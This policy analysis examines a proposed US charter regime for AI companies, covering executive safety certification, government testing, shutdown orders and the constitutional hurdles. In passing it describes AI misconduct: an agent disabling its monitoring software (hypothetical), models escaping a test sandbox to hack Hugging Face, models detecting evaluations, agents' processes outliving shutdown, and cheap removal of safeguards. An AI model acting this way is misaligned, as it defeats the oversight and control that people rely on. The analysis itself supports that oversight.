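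Investors responded to some of the first certifications in the summer of 2002 but not to others. Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem, in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (2007), studied nearly 700 large companies with the same deadline and found no meaningful market response. Beverly Hirtle, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (2006) that the shares of 42 banking companies rose. Investors may have learned more from a personal guarantee at banks because banks are unusually hard for outsiders to value, and AI companies are at least as hard to judge from outside.

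Executives' behaviour matters more than share prices. *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management* (2008), by Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys, found that companies manipulated their accounting estimates less after 2002 but did more to raise reported profits through business decisions, such as cutting research spending. The act changed many rules at once, so neither change can be attributed to the signatures alone. But an AI company could respond in a similar way, by improving the figures it must certify and moving the risk elsewhere. If executives had to certify only released models, for example, the company could use a riskier one internally.

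Criminal cases have been difficult because a signature does not prove that the person who signed knew the statement was false. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth was the first chief executive to stand trial under the certification law, over a fraud of about $2.7 billion. Five former finance chiefs pleaded guilty, and some testified against him. Scrushy said they had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him on all counts in 2005.

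The act also lets the Securities and Exchange Commission make a company's chief executive and finance chief repay bonuses and profits on their shares if misconduct forces the company to correct its accounts, even if someone else was responsible and they knew nothing about it. In 2011 Maynard Jenkins, a former chief executive of the car parts retailer CSK Auto, agreed to return $2.8 million, although the commission had not accused him of taking part in the fraud. A similar rule would give AI executives a reason to look for problems they might otherwise prefer not to hear about.

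Safety is also harder to certify than accounts. Accountants have detailed standards for measuring revenue, and outside auditors check the result. Nobody has an equivalent standard for an AI model's safety, so an executive could honestly certify almost any model as safe. A better certificate would cover facts: which tests the company ran, what incidents occurred, which safeguards failed and whether the safety officer objected. It should also cover misleading omissions, as the Sarbanes-Oxley certificates do, because the Supreme Court held in *Bronston v. United States* (1973) that a misleading answer is not perjury if it is literally true.

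### How the duties could work without winning votes

The case for these provisions is stronger if the directors, the officer and the certificates work together, which would not require the three new directors to win a vote. Suppose an engineer finds that an AI agent has been disabling the software that monitors it. The engineer tells the chief safety officer, who sends the board a written warning. The safety specialist on the board asks what executives have done about it, and the minutes record the answer. At the end of the quarter, the chief executive has to sign a certificate that lists serious incidents. Omitting this incident would be risky, because prosecutors could use the warning and the minutes to prove that the chief executive knew about it.

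At many companies that file Sarbanes-Oxley certifications, executives ask the managers below them to sign for their own parts of the accounts, and those managers ask their staff to do the same. Each person then has a reason to report a problem before taking responsibility for it.

Directors can also face lawsuits if they fail to set up such a chain. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria that killed three people in 2015. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's highest court let a shareholder sue the directors because the board apparently had no system for hearing about food safety. Boeing's directors settled a comparable case over the 737 MAX for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. Executives would have to serve a prison sentence themselves, which is one reason the criminal penalties in Jayapal's framework could matter more to them than a large settlement.

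The threat of prosecution could also make people stop writing things down. An executive may ask for warnings by telephone, or have lawyers commission the tests so that the company can try to keep the results confidential. Congress could require the safety officer to send serious warnings to the Charter Authority and the board at the same time, and protect employees who report that someone has suppressed a warning.

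Food law goes further and sometimes punishes executives without proof that they knew of a violation. Austin and Peter DeCoster, who ran an Iowa egg company, each received three months in prison in 2015 after its eggs caused a large salmonella outbreak. They had pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour that did not require prosecutors to show they knew the eggs were contaminated. Such a rule removes the incentive to stay ignorant, but it could also send an AI executive to prison for a failure that nobody yet knows how to prevent. Jayapal's proposal to punish "reckless or repeated offenses" would be less severe. It would put a chief executive who ignored a safety officer's written warning at risk of conviction, but probably not one whose company had tested carefully and missed something.

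## Can the government test AI systems before release and shut them down?

Jayapal would have the federal government test AI systems for safety instead of leaving that to the companies. Officials would decide whether a system is high-risk, test it in an isolated facility, approve or refuse its release, keep testing it once it is in use, and order a shutdown in an emergency. The government has some experience with each of these tasks, but on a much smaller scale than the proposal would require.

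### Deciding which systems are high-risk

Classifying a system takes lawyers and engineers but little computing power. If the threshold were based on computing operations, an official could classify a model in a day from the developer's records. Classifying by use could take weeks, because officials would have to check who will use the system and for what. Classifying by capability would require some testing before officials could decide whether a model needs the full test. They could give each model a short screening test and save the full one for models that score above a certain level.

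The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, criticised another plan for mandatory federal testing because it relied on the term "severe risk" without defining it. The institute compared the problem to a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, which four years later still had no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident.

The definition also determines how many testers the government needs. Suppose a full test takes ten specialists 30 days. One team could test 12 systems a year, so 100 high-risk releases a year would require nine teams, or 90 people. A thousand releases would require 840 people. A definition based on use, like the European Union's, could easily cover a thousand releases a year.

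### Inside an isolated test facility

A facility is isolated if a model inside it cannot reach the internet or any outside computer. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment, got onto the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Rep. Lieu's office, *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). But isolation prevents testers from seeing what a model would do with real tools and websites, so they have to build imitations of them.

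Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests whether frontier models can break into simulated company networks. In 2024, it and its American counterpart tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release, so a public laboratory can do such testing when developers cooperate. A break-in means less if nobody is defending the simulated network. Testers also have to keep building harder networks, because a network that one model can't break into may be easy for the next.

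Testers would need more access than a customer has. They would want the model's written reasoning, details of its training, and a version without safeguards, to see what the model could do if someone bypassed them. Moving a model's parameters to a government building would give spies a second place to steal them from. It could also be technically awkward, since Google builds Gemini to run on Google's own chips. Officials could instead take control of a sealed-off part of the developer's data center, which would be cheaper but would give the company more chances to influence the test.

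Testers must repeat long tasks many times to find rare behaviour, which raises computing costs. A server with eight of Nvidia's leading chips costs several hundred thousand dollars, and the largest models may need more than one server. Recent models also often detect that they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave elsewhere.

### How much proof is enough

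Under the framework, a company would have to show that its system is safe. Suppose the Charter Authority defined "safe" as giving dangerous help in fewer than one in a million conversations. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance falls below 5 percent when *n* is about 3/*p*, so testers would need about 3 million conversations with no failures. A chatbot with a billion conversations a day could pass this test and still give dangerous help up to 1,000 times a day.

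The calculation also assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones. Good testers look for requests that make the system fail, because criminals will too, but then they can't tell from those tests how often it would fail in ordinary use.

Drug approval deals with a narrower question, whether a drug works for a particular condition and whether its benefits outweigh its risks. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from well-controlled studies. Clinical trials typically take six or seven years, and the agency then aims to decide on a standard application for a new compound within about a year. It charged about $4.7 million for a full application in fiscal 2026, compared with the roughly $1 billion it takes to develop a typical new drug, including spending on drugs that fail.

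An approved drug is a fixed molecule with a stated dose and use. Doctors may prescribe it for other uses, but the FDA has not approved those. A general-purpose model can write a wedding speech or search for flaws in a hospital's software, depending on what users ask it to do. Approving it only for writing speeches would do little to stop people from using it to find software flaws.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission asks for "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" of public health and safety. NuScale, an American company that designs small reactors, applied for approval at the end of 2016. It says it spent more than $500 million and 2 million hours of labour on the application. The commission's staff finished their safety review in August 2020, and the commission certified the design in January 2023. By then NuScale wanted to raise each reactor's output from 50 to 77 megawatts. It needed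 a separate approval for that, which it received in May 2025.

AI developers cannot calculate how a model will behave the way reactor engineers can calculate how a given design will behave if a particular pump fails. AI models also change much more often than reactor designs. A developer that updates its model every 30 days and waits 90 days for each approval would always have three versions under review.

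The FDA's rules for medical software offer a partial solution. Since 2022 the agency has had explicit power to approve a device together with a plan for future changes to it. The maker of a program that reads scans can specify what it will update and how it will check the results, and then make those changes without a new application. An AI developer could use a similar plan for bug fixes and faster responses. Further training that might add dangerous capabilities would still need a new test.

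### The federal center and its budget

The closest thing the United States has to a federal testing agency for AI is a center within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), described in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), it was renamed after an executive order of 29 September, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". NASA is also revising its terminology because of the order, according to the updated version of its *What is Super Intelligence?* (2024).

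The center evaluates models for demonstrable risks, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It relies on voluntary agreements with developers, which don't give it the power to stop a release. In May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that include testing before deployment (NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match the Trump administration's priorities.

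Its budget is small. IFP, a think tank that wants the center to grow, puts its operating budget at $15 million, while Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire* gives $10 million for fiscal 2026. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year in salary and overheads, $15 million would pay for 60 people, with nothing left for computers. Britain's institute has had about £66 million a year. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Rep. Obernolte thinks the American center needs close to $100 million, and a summary from Rep. Trahan's office shows that their draft bill would authorise that amount for each year from 2027 to 2029. Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

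It is also unclear whether the government would share what it finds. On 26 June, Senator Budd's office (2026) sent the White House a letter about reports that officials had told the center to stop publishing its test results. An agency that decides which products may go on sale would have to publish far more than those results, because without the evidence a company could hardly contest a refusal and the public could not judge an approval.

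President Trump's June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave much of the work to the intelligence agencies. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' hacking skills to decide which are advanced enough to count as "covered". Developers can volunteer a model for a review of up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this process to create mandatory licensing.

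Even a voluntary review met resistance. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, describes the signed order as a scaled-back version of the draft that Trump rejected in May, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks had raised concerns. Thirty days may be enough to check a model for known hacking skills, but it is too short to study how people come to depend on a chatbot, a harm on Jayapal's list.

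In the plan that the Institute for Security and Technology criticised, the developer could release its model after the deadline even if testing was unfinished, so models would be released untested if the center were understaffed. Under Jayapal's framework the developer would have to wait, and a shortage of testers would delay the whole industry. Companies and their customers would then press the Charter Authority to approve models faster.

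Congress could use some existing facilities for testing. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, would send advanced systems to the Department of Energy for testing, MeriTalk reported. The department's laboratories have supercomputers and long experience guarding nuclear secrets, but they would have to hire people who know how to test AI. Under a plan from ARI (2026), an advocacy group, the government would test models and inspect safety practices at each developer the plan covers. Inspectors could see how a company uses a model internally, which a test before release would miss.

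### China's registration system

China already requires approval for chatbots before the public can use them. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. A company whose service could influence public opinion must assess the service's security and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The rules do not apply to systems that a company uses only internally.

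By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 services, 238 of them in that year. Local offices registered another 105 products in 2024 through a lighter procedure for those built on a model that has already passed. Jayapal's framework could use a similar procedure for start-ups that build on OpenAI's or Google's models.

China can process so many services partly because companies do most of the testing themselves, against fixed targets. Under a technical standard from 2024, a company draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of forbidden test questions, but no more than 5 percent of legitimate ones. Officials can test the model with their own questions before they register it.

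The main purpose of China's registration system is political control. The standard's list of risks begins with violations of "core socialist values", including incitement to overthrow the state. Training a model to avoid forbidden subjects and checking its answers with a set of questions takes far less work than finding out whether it can hack into a power company. Chinese developers have produced some of the world's best open-weight models under compulsory registration, which is good evidence that it need not destroy an AI industry, but does not show that officials can recognise a catastrophic risk before release.

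### Testing systems already in use

Jayapal would let certified nonprofits as well as officials test systems after release. The Volkswagen emissions fraud is a good argument for this, because the cars' software could recognise an official laboratory test. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, paid researchers at West Virginia University to measure emissions on the road, where one car exceeded the legal limit by up to 35 times. Regulators followed up on these results and found the cheating software.

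Outside testers of AI systems would need accounts that look ordinary, so that neither the company nor the model could easily treat them differently. They would also need legal protection, because companies' terms of service often forbid attempts to get around safeguards. Their computing costs would be modest because the company would run the model, but testing would never be finished, because customers keep connecting models to new tools. Officials could learn more from records of real conversations, but these contain private information, so a framework meant to limit surveillance would have to restrict who may read them.

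### Stopping a model on a company's own servers

When a model runs on a developer's own computers, the developer can withdraw it within hours. On 12 June 2026, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order arrived in the afternoon, and Anthropic took both models offline the same day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Access would begin to return on 1 July, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026).

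The speed of the shutdown supports Jayapal's proposal, but the procedure behind it does not. Anthropic said the order did not specify the national security concern. The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". Fable 5 was also easy to shut down because it had been on general release for less than a week, so few customers could have come to depend on it.

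Federal mine inspectors already have the kind of power Jayapal wants to give AI inspectors. An inspector who finds an imminent danger must order everyone out of the affected part of the mine at once, and the operator can contest the order afterwards. But a mine inspector can measure the methane in a tunnel, while an AI inspector would seldom have such clear evidence, and one mistaken order could cut off millions of users. The Charter Authority could let an inspector stop a test or a single feature, and require a senior official to approve any broader shutdown.

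Jayapal's outline has less detail on shutdowns than the AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, presented in July. Under that bill, the Department of Homeland Security could order anything from limits on user access to a full shutdown. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* reports that a company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration but would have to obey in the meantime. The company would also have to preserve the model's parameters and operating records, which investigators would need to find out what went wrong.

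However, the bill's definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during structured testing, so the escape of OpenAI's models in July, one of the sponsors' own examples, apparently would not have triggered the emergency power. Jayapal should not copy that exception.

A shutdown also has to reach every copy of a model. Cloud companies run some developers' models for their own customers, so an order to the developer alone might leave the model running elsewhere. An AI agent may also have started programs on other computers, and these can keep running after the model stops. Regular drills would show whether a company can find and stop all of these copies and programs.

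### Models that anyone can download

A shutdown order cannot recall an open-weight model. The developer can take the files off its website, and the government can tell American cloud companies to stop offering them, but anyone who has already downloaded the model can keep running it on their own machines. Safeguards do not solve the problem, because users can remove them by training the model a little further. Pranav Gade, Simon Lermen and colleagues reported in *BadLlama* (2023) that they had done this to one of Meta's models for less than $200.

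Read literally, the requirement to maintain an emergency shutdown capability would therefore prohibit chartered companies from releasing open-weight models. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, has published its OLMo models with their training data and code so other researchers can study them. If the institute counted as an AI company, it would have to stop releasing such models or find an exemption. Outside safety researchers would also be worse off, because open models let them run experiments that a company might not allow on its own servers.

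An American ban on open-weight models would improve safety less than it seems to, because foreign developers would keep releasing theirs. Z.ai, a Chinese company, released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and the federal center then assessed it. The center could warn people about what it found but could not withdraw the model. A charter would give the government no more power over a foreign company that does no business in the United States. A ban might move users to Chinese models.

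Still, the best American models may have dangerous abilities that no downloadable model yet has, and delaying their spread would give hospitals and utilities time to repair their software. A bill could apply the shutdown rule only to models that companies host, and require a stricter test before a developer releases a powerful open-weight model. Testers would assume that users will remove the safeguards. The developer could also offer the model on its own servers for the first six months, while the company can still withdraw it. Small models with no dangerous abilities could be exempt from these steps.

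### Why supporters would test anyway

Supporters of the framework can accept most of these difficulties and still prefer testing. Drug trials miss dangers too. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker sold it for five years before withdrawing it because it increased the risk of heart attacks. Few people concluded that companies should sell drugs without trials. A test that catches half of the dangerous models is valuable if the ones it catches could have killed thousands of people.

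Even an inconclusive test can be useful. If officials learn that a model is unusually good at finding flaws in software, they can warn the software's owners before criminals can use the model. Developers also have a reason to look for problems themselves if a failed test will delay their product.

Money should not be an obstacle either. The $100 million a year that Obernolte suggests is about one seven-thousandth of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend on data centers in 2026, and charter fees could cover it. After Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees in 1992 and hire more reviewers, the agency's review times fell by about half within a decade. Hiring qualified people would be harder, because the AI companies want the same specialists and can pay them more.

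This defence works best when there are few models and testers know how to measure the dangers. If testing each release takes ten people 30 days, as assumed earlier, 36 frontier releases a year would need only 30 specialists. They could realistically test whether those models help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, though the teams would need experts in both fields. An agency could not realistically show that thousands of high-risk systems are safe in every respect, and if it tried, it would probably do the important tests badly.

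Customers may also trust an approved model too much, and its developer may use the approval as a defense against lawsuits. Makers of medical devices have done so. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that because the FDA had approved a heart catheter, the federal statute on devices displaced most of an injured patient's claims under state law. Jayapal's decision to leave state law in place would guard against that result. Someone harmed by an approved model could still sue, and the developer would still have a reason to look for dangers that the government's testers had missed.

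## Could it pass Congress and survive in court?

Congress would have to pass a law before the government could require any of this testing. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists the inquiries Democrats have promised once the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. But President Trump stays in office until January 2029 and can veto their bills, so the whole framework is very unlikely to become law before then, though parts of it have a better chance.

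### From committee to the president's desk

Unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends, so Jayapal has little reason to introduce a charter bill before January. The House would probably send it to several committees, because Judiciary handles antitrust, Energy and Commerce handles consumer protection, and Ways and Means handles taxes. Any of them could rewrite or ignore its part. Jayapal's 2021 platforms bill got through Judiciary and then stalled, although Democrats controlled both chambers.

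If House leaders did bring a charter bill to a vote, it could lose over 30 Democratic votes and still pass. Democrats will hold more than 250 of the 435 seats, according to *House Democrats will start their majority focused on boosting healthcare* (Freking, 2026).

The proposal would be harder to pass in the Senate, where a minority can block most bills by refusing to end debate (a filibuster). Ending debate takes 60 of the 100 votes. Democrats will have 56, so they will need at least four Republicans, as Associated Press' *Schumer tells AP Democratic majority will start with bills on stock trading* (2026) explains. Many of the new Democratic senators also represent conservative-leaning states and may not support federal charters themselves.

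A simple majority of senators could abolish the filibuster. Some Democrats favour this, but others are uneasy after using the filibuster to block many of Trump's priorities. Abolishing it would make little difference to a charter bill before 2029, because Trump could still veto the bill. On election night he posted a picture of a red hat reading "VETO". Overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Democrats would need votes from 11 Republican senators and nearly 40 Republican representatives.

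Budget reconciliation, a procedure for tax and spending bills, avoids the filibuster. Chuck Schumer of New York, the incoming majority leader, says Democrats are ready to use it (Rainey 2026, *Schumer Lays Out Senate Democrats' 2027 Agenda*). The Monopoly Data Tax and the payments to the public might qualify. Board seats, safety tests and ownership limits would not, because Senate rules exclude provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. Trump could still veto a reconciliation bill.

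Ed Mills, who manages policy research at the financial firm Raymond James, said in AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) that Democrats could also add AI rules to the bills Congress must pass every year. He thinks a crisis could build enough support to overcome Trump's opposition, and that legislation is much more likely than people expect. A testing requirement a few pages long could go into an annual defence bill, but it would be much harder to add a new agency that decides whether Amazon may keep its cloud business.

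### What Democrats plan for 2027

*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (Associated Press, 4 December 2026) reports that Democrats argue the rapid growth of AI demands action. They disagree on how much. Schumer wants to start with health insurance, tariffs, the minimum wage and a ban on stock trading by officials. He plans to turn to AI regulation later in 2027, at the top of a list of bills that need more work in committee. That list may also include breaking up some monopolies, but his example was food companies. He is keeping the largest changes, such as a new tax system, for a Democratic president to sign in 2029. Chartering an entire industry is closer in scale to those changes.

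Other leading Democrats have stated narrower aims. Lori Trahan plans to push for independent experts to evaluate leading models and for a law clarifying that companies can be held responsible when their AI systems cause harm. Zoe Lofgren, who is seeking to chair the House Science Committee, wants "responsible regulations" that also foster innovation. Greg Casar wants AI executives to testify under oath. Ted Lieu has promised public hearings and is helping draft a list of priorities for Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming speaker.

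Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan, has the position closest to Jayapal's. He campaigned for an independent agency with the power to police companies that develop AI, which makes him a plausible Senate partner for her. Her proposal is still an outline, so it cannot formally have cosponsors until someone introduces it as a bill. She announced it under her own name, whereas Sanders and Casar launched their ban with a sponsor in each chamber.

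Jayapal would also have to win over Democrats who prefer to work with Republicans. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a split in June between Democrats who favour compromise and those who want sweeping regulation. On the compromise side, George Whitesides and Don Beyer are starting a House caucus on AI safety with the Republican Nathaniel Moran. Whitesides says that doing nothing and banning AI are not the only options. Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan has proposed a joint House-Senate committee on AI safety, modelled on the one that oversaw nuclear technology from 1946. Jayapal might welcome that committee, since Congress would need members and staff who understood AI companies if it had to judge hundreds of them.

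### What voters have been asked

Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 percent of Americans thought the country should establish safety guardrails for AI systems and 74 percent did not trust the leaders of AI companies. In an October Reuters poll, most voters wanted the government to write new regulations. These results are encouraging for regulation in general, but "guardrails" could mean anything from a warning label to a charter, and almost everyone favours safety when a question mentions no drawbacks.

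In the spring of 2025, Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules. So most people would probably accept slower releases, but Gallup did not ask whether they would let the government close a company whose chatbot they use every day.

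### A separate act for each large company

AI companies would immediately challenge a charter law in court. They would have little chance of showing that Congress lacks power over their industry, because they sell across state lines and the Supreme Court upheld Congress's power to charter a bank in *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819). Their better arguments are about how Congress would use that power.

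Congress could not leave the approval of charters to a vote of one chamber or of a committee, including the committee Slotkin proposes. In 1975 the House of Representatives voted to deport Jagdish Chadha, a student from Kenya who had overstayed his visa, after the Justice Department had agreed to let him stay. The Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that the House could not do this alone, because Congress can change someone's legal rights only by passing a measure in both chambers and presenting it to the president. Under this rule, Congress could still charter each company through an ordinary act, and it could write an expiry date into the charter from the start.

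If drafted correctly, the proposal would thus give the president a veto over every large AI company. PYMNTS's *Democrats Roll Out Wave of AI Bills as Voter Concerns Mount* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent months seeking assurances from the Pentagon that its models would not be used for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Under Jayapal's framework, Anthropic would need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers, to stay in business.

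The Constitution also forbids bills of attainder, laws that punish a particular person or group without a trial. Under *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services* (1977), courts ask whether the burden resembles a historical punishment, whether it serves a purpose other than punishment, and whether lawmakers meant to punish. The Supreme Court has never settled whether this protection covers companies, but lower courts have ruled on companies' claims. In *BellSouth v. FCC* (1998), a federal appeals court upheld a law that named the Bell telephone companies and restricted their electronic publishing, because Congress wanted to stop them from abusing their control of local networks. In *Consolidated Edison v. Pataki* (2002), another court struck down a New York law that made one utility pay for a nuclear plant's shutdown after the legislature declared the company at fault.

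Jayapal's general ownership rules would be safe under either decision. An act revoking one company's charter for misconduct would look much more like the New York law. Congress could avoid this problem by leaving punishment to the Charter Authority and the courts.

A refusal to grant a charter is harder for a court to remedy. If Congress never votes on a company's application, there is no act for a court to strike down, and no judge can order Congress to pass one. A small company turned down by the Charter Authority would get written reasons and could appeal, while a large one might get neither. Letting the Authority decide on companies of every size would fix this flaw in the design.

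### Is a licence to release a model a prior restraint?

A prior restraint is a government order that stops speech before anyone hears it. Courts have presumed such orders unconstitutional since *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). When officials license speech, as film censors once did, *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) requires them to decide quickly, get a prompt court ruling and bear the burden of proof. Jayapal's framework would instead put the burden of proof on the company.

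All this matters only if releasing a model counts as speech. AI companies can point to Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who needed an export licence to publish an encryption program in the 1990s. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that the licensing scheme was a prior restraint. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. A developer who publishes an open-weight model is in a similar position. Companies can also argue that people have a right to receive a chatbot's output, regardless of who or what counts as its author.

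The government would reply that it is testing a product for what it does. Courts have allowed limits on software because of its function even when the code also expresses ideas. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, in a suit over a teenager's suicide, declined at that early stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. The same year, in *TikTok v. Garland*, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market. The justices assumed that the law affected speech but accepted it because Congress was worried about a foreign adversary collecting Americans' data, not about what people posted.

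How strictly a court would review a refusal therefore depends largely on the reason for it. A ban on chatbots that promote eating disorders would face much stricter review than a test of whether a model can break into a power company's network, because the ban concerns the content of what chatbots write, while the test concerns a model's function. Drafters could require approval before release only for a short list of dangerous capabilities, leave other harms to lawsuits after release, set a deadline for each decision and guarantee a fast appeal. If a court applied *Freedman* in full, however, the government would have to prove that a model was dangerous, and Jayapal's plan would lose its main difference from the FRONTIER Act.

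Requiring Congress to approve charters would be the most vulnerable part here too. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that let a mayor refuse permits for newspaper racks for almost any reason. Congress would have even more freedom than the mayor to refuse a charter, and it would have no deadline to decide.

The ownership rules also raise a free-speech question, and the precedents conflict. In 1978 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on owning a newspaper and a broadcasting station in the same town, partly because broadcast frequencies are scarce. But in 1994 a federal appeals court struck down a law that stopped telephone companies from selling their own video programmes to their telephone customers, a restriction very close to Jayapal's separation of infrastructure from AI systems. The appeals court thought a milder rule could have prevented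 unfair treatment of rivals. Congress repealed the law before the Supreme Court could decide the case. A bill would be easier to defend if it came with evidence that equal-service rules had failed.

### Would a forced sale take a company's property?

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. When the government only restricts what owners may do with their property, courts usually apply *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), which weighs the owner's loss, the owner's expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action. In that case, the Supreme Court allowed New York to forbid an office tower above Grand Central Terminal without paying for the lost rent.

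Amazon could sell whichever business it gave up, its cloud or its models, and keep the money. The Supreme Court upheld a comparable breakup in *North American Co. v. SEC* (1946), where a 1935 law required a holding company with electric utilities across the country to give up most of them. The court found no taking of property, since shareholders would receive either the shares in those utilities or their fair value.

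Companies would have a stronger claim if a very short deadline forced them to sell a business for a fraction of its value, or if the business could not survive on its own, as Gemini might not without Google's chips. A bill could address both problems by giving companies several years to sell and allowing supply contracts in the meantime.

Jayapal might argue that a charter is a privilege, so a company that wants one must accept the terms. The Supreme Court has accepted this kind of argument in one case and rejected it in another. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) it held that a pesticide maker who hands over trade secrets to get a product registered, knowing that the government may use or disclose them, has no claim for payment. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) it refused to let the government demand part of farmers' raisin crops as a condition of selling the rest. The court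 said the cases differed because raisins, unlike pesticides, are not dangerous but "a healthy snack". A model that could help someone make a virus is more like the pesticide than an app that sorts holiday photos is. The distinction therefore favours a charter limited to dangerous models, at least where a company has to give the government its model's parameters for testing.

The Monopoly Data Tax could run into a related limit if it applied to profits from many years ago. In *United States v. Carlton* (1994), the Supreme Court upheld a tax change that applied to transactions from a little over a year earlier, and stressed that this period was modest. A tax on ten or twenty years of past profits from personal data would invite a serious challenge that a tax on future profits would avoid.

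### Fines, closures and emergency orders

In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a defendant has a right to a jury trial when the Securities and Exchange Commission seeks to fine him for fraud. The Charter Authority might likewise have to go to court to impose large fines. Revoking a charter could be easier. In *Oil States v. Greene's Energy* (2018), the court let officials cancel a patent without a jury, comparing patents to the right to run a toll bridge, which Congress can grant while reserving the power to take it back. This gives the charter a legal advantage over an ordinary rule backed by fines. But companies would reply that a charter, unlike a patent or a toll bridge franchise, gives them no new right, because it only lets them continue what they were already doing lawfully.

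An inspector could probably order a shutdown without a hearing if the company got a hearing soon afterwards. The Supreme Court approved such orders for dangerous surface mines in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981). The mining law gave inspectors objective criteria for identifying an imminent danger, and a charter bill would need to do the same.

### How much Congress can leave to the Charter Authority

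Congress may let an agency fill in the details of a law if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has rarely found that a law lacked one. In 1943 it upheld broadcast licensing "in the public interest." In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it voted 6–3 to uphold a telephone and internet service fund that the Federal Communications Commission finances with charges on phone companies. The Court also upheld the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding from outside the yearly budget in 2024, so paying for the Authority with charter fees should not be a legal problem.

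The banking case *Fahey v. Mallonee* (1947) would help opponents more. The Supreme Court allowed very loose standards for taking over failing savings associations because bankers and regulators had long experience of what sound practice meant. But it warned that Congress might not be able to authorise "new crimes in uncharted fields" under standards that loose. Jayapal wants criminal penalties in AI safety, which is such a field.

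Better drafting could fix nearly all of these problems. Congress would have to define "AI company", "high-risk" and the offences for which an executive can go to prison. It would also have to give the Authority a list of factors for judging safety. Certified nonprofits could test systems and report what they find, but officials would have to make the decisions.

### Who could dismiss the regulator

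Jayapal's supporters would want to stop a president who favours the industry or wants to punish a critic from firing the Authority's leaders. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court let Congress protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal except for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. But in *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), it rejected the same protection for the director of an agency led by one person, reasoning that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, who answers to voters for its use.

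*Trump v. Slaughter* concerned multi-member commissions, whose protections against removal *Seila Law* had left in place. Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the FTC, in March 2025 without citing any of the reasons the law permits. In September 2025 the Supreme Court let the dismissal take effect while it considered whether to overrule *Humphrey's Executor*. The Authority would write rules, inspect companies and shut them down, which is far more executive power than the court attributed to the FTC in 1935. Its designers should assume that a president could dismiss its leaders at will.

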